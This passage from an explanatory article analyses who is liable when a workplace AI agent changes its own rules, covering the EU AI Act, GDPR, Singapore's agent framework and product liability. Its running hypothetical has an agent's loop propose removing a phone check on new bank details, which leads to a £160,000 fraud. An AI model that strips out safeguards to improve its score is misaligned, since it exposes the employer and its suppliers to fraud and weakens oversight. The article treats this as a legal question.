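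In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access in advance, make named people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and prepare the people who use it. It also recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. The framework addresses the invoice company's everyday problems more directly than anything in Annex III, but no employer can be fined for ignoring it. Existing Singapore law still applies to whatever the agent does.

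| Measure | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, employment uses | Yes | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, automated decisions | Yes | In force since 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive | Through national laws | Due by 2 December 2026, with some states late |
| California SB 947 | Yes | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
| New South Wales amendments | Yes, once they start | Main duties had no start date in June 2026 |
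| Singapore's framework for agents | No | Published in January 2026 |

Voluntary standards can have legal effects. If a provider follows the EU's official "harmonised" standards, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. International standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, don't create that presumption on their own, but a court may still treat them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

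### Who is responsible when the agent has changed itself?

Suppose the invoice company buys its agent from a software supplier, which built it on another company's model. The agent's loop then drafts the rule to accept new bank details without a phone call, the accounts manager approves it, and £160,000 goes to fraudsters.

The employer bears the loss first, because it still owes the real suppliers. It also can't shift the blame to the agent, which isn't a legal person. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger wrong advice, and ordered the airline to pay. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the principle is conventional. Similarly, Holding Redlich writes that a business in New South Wales is responsible for safety risks even if another company's algorithm allocates the work.

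Whether the employer can recover money from the software supplier depends mainly on their contract, which may cap the supplier's liability. The employer's claim is stronger if the supplier's default settings let the loop remove a safeguard, and weaker if the employer turned on automatic approval against the supplier's advice. Suppliers may also be directly liable to people their systems harm. In 2024 a US federal court allowed a job applicant to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells recruitment software, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

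A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether software is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms, such as injury or damage to private property, so the directive wouldn't help the invoice company recover its £160,000. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so other claims depend largely on national law.

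The AI Act requires the model's developer to tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. A new instruction in the harness doesn't alter the model, so the developer is unlikely to be responsible for the bank-details rule unless it broke a specific promise. An employer that retrains a model can become a model provider itself, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, which is far more than an accounts department could manage.

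Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an employer takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, such as managing staff. It must then carry out a conformity assessment and prepare technical documentation. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

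The amended Act requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A supplier of invoice software has a strong reason to specify this. If the loop then starts to allocate work by clerks' speed, the employer could have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

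Article 25 doesn't specify who has modified a system that modifies itself. If the accounts manager approved the change, the employer seems the natural answer. If the supplier designed the loop to apply such changes automatically, there is a good case that the supplier remains responsible. Both may have contributed, since the supplier built the loop and the employer chose the score it optimises. The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so the courts haven't yet had to decide. The employer and supplier would do well to agree in their contract who bears the costs, though a contract can't remove duties that the Act imposes.

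The manager who approved the rule is unlikely to be personally liable to the fraud victims. Employers are usually liable to outsiders for mistakes staff make in the course of their work, and many countries limit what an employer can recover from an employee for ordinary carelessness. The manager could still face discipline. A dismissal would be easier to defend if the proposal had stated that the rule removed a fraud check than if it had described the change as a routine fix for delays.
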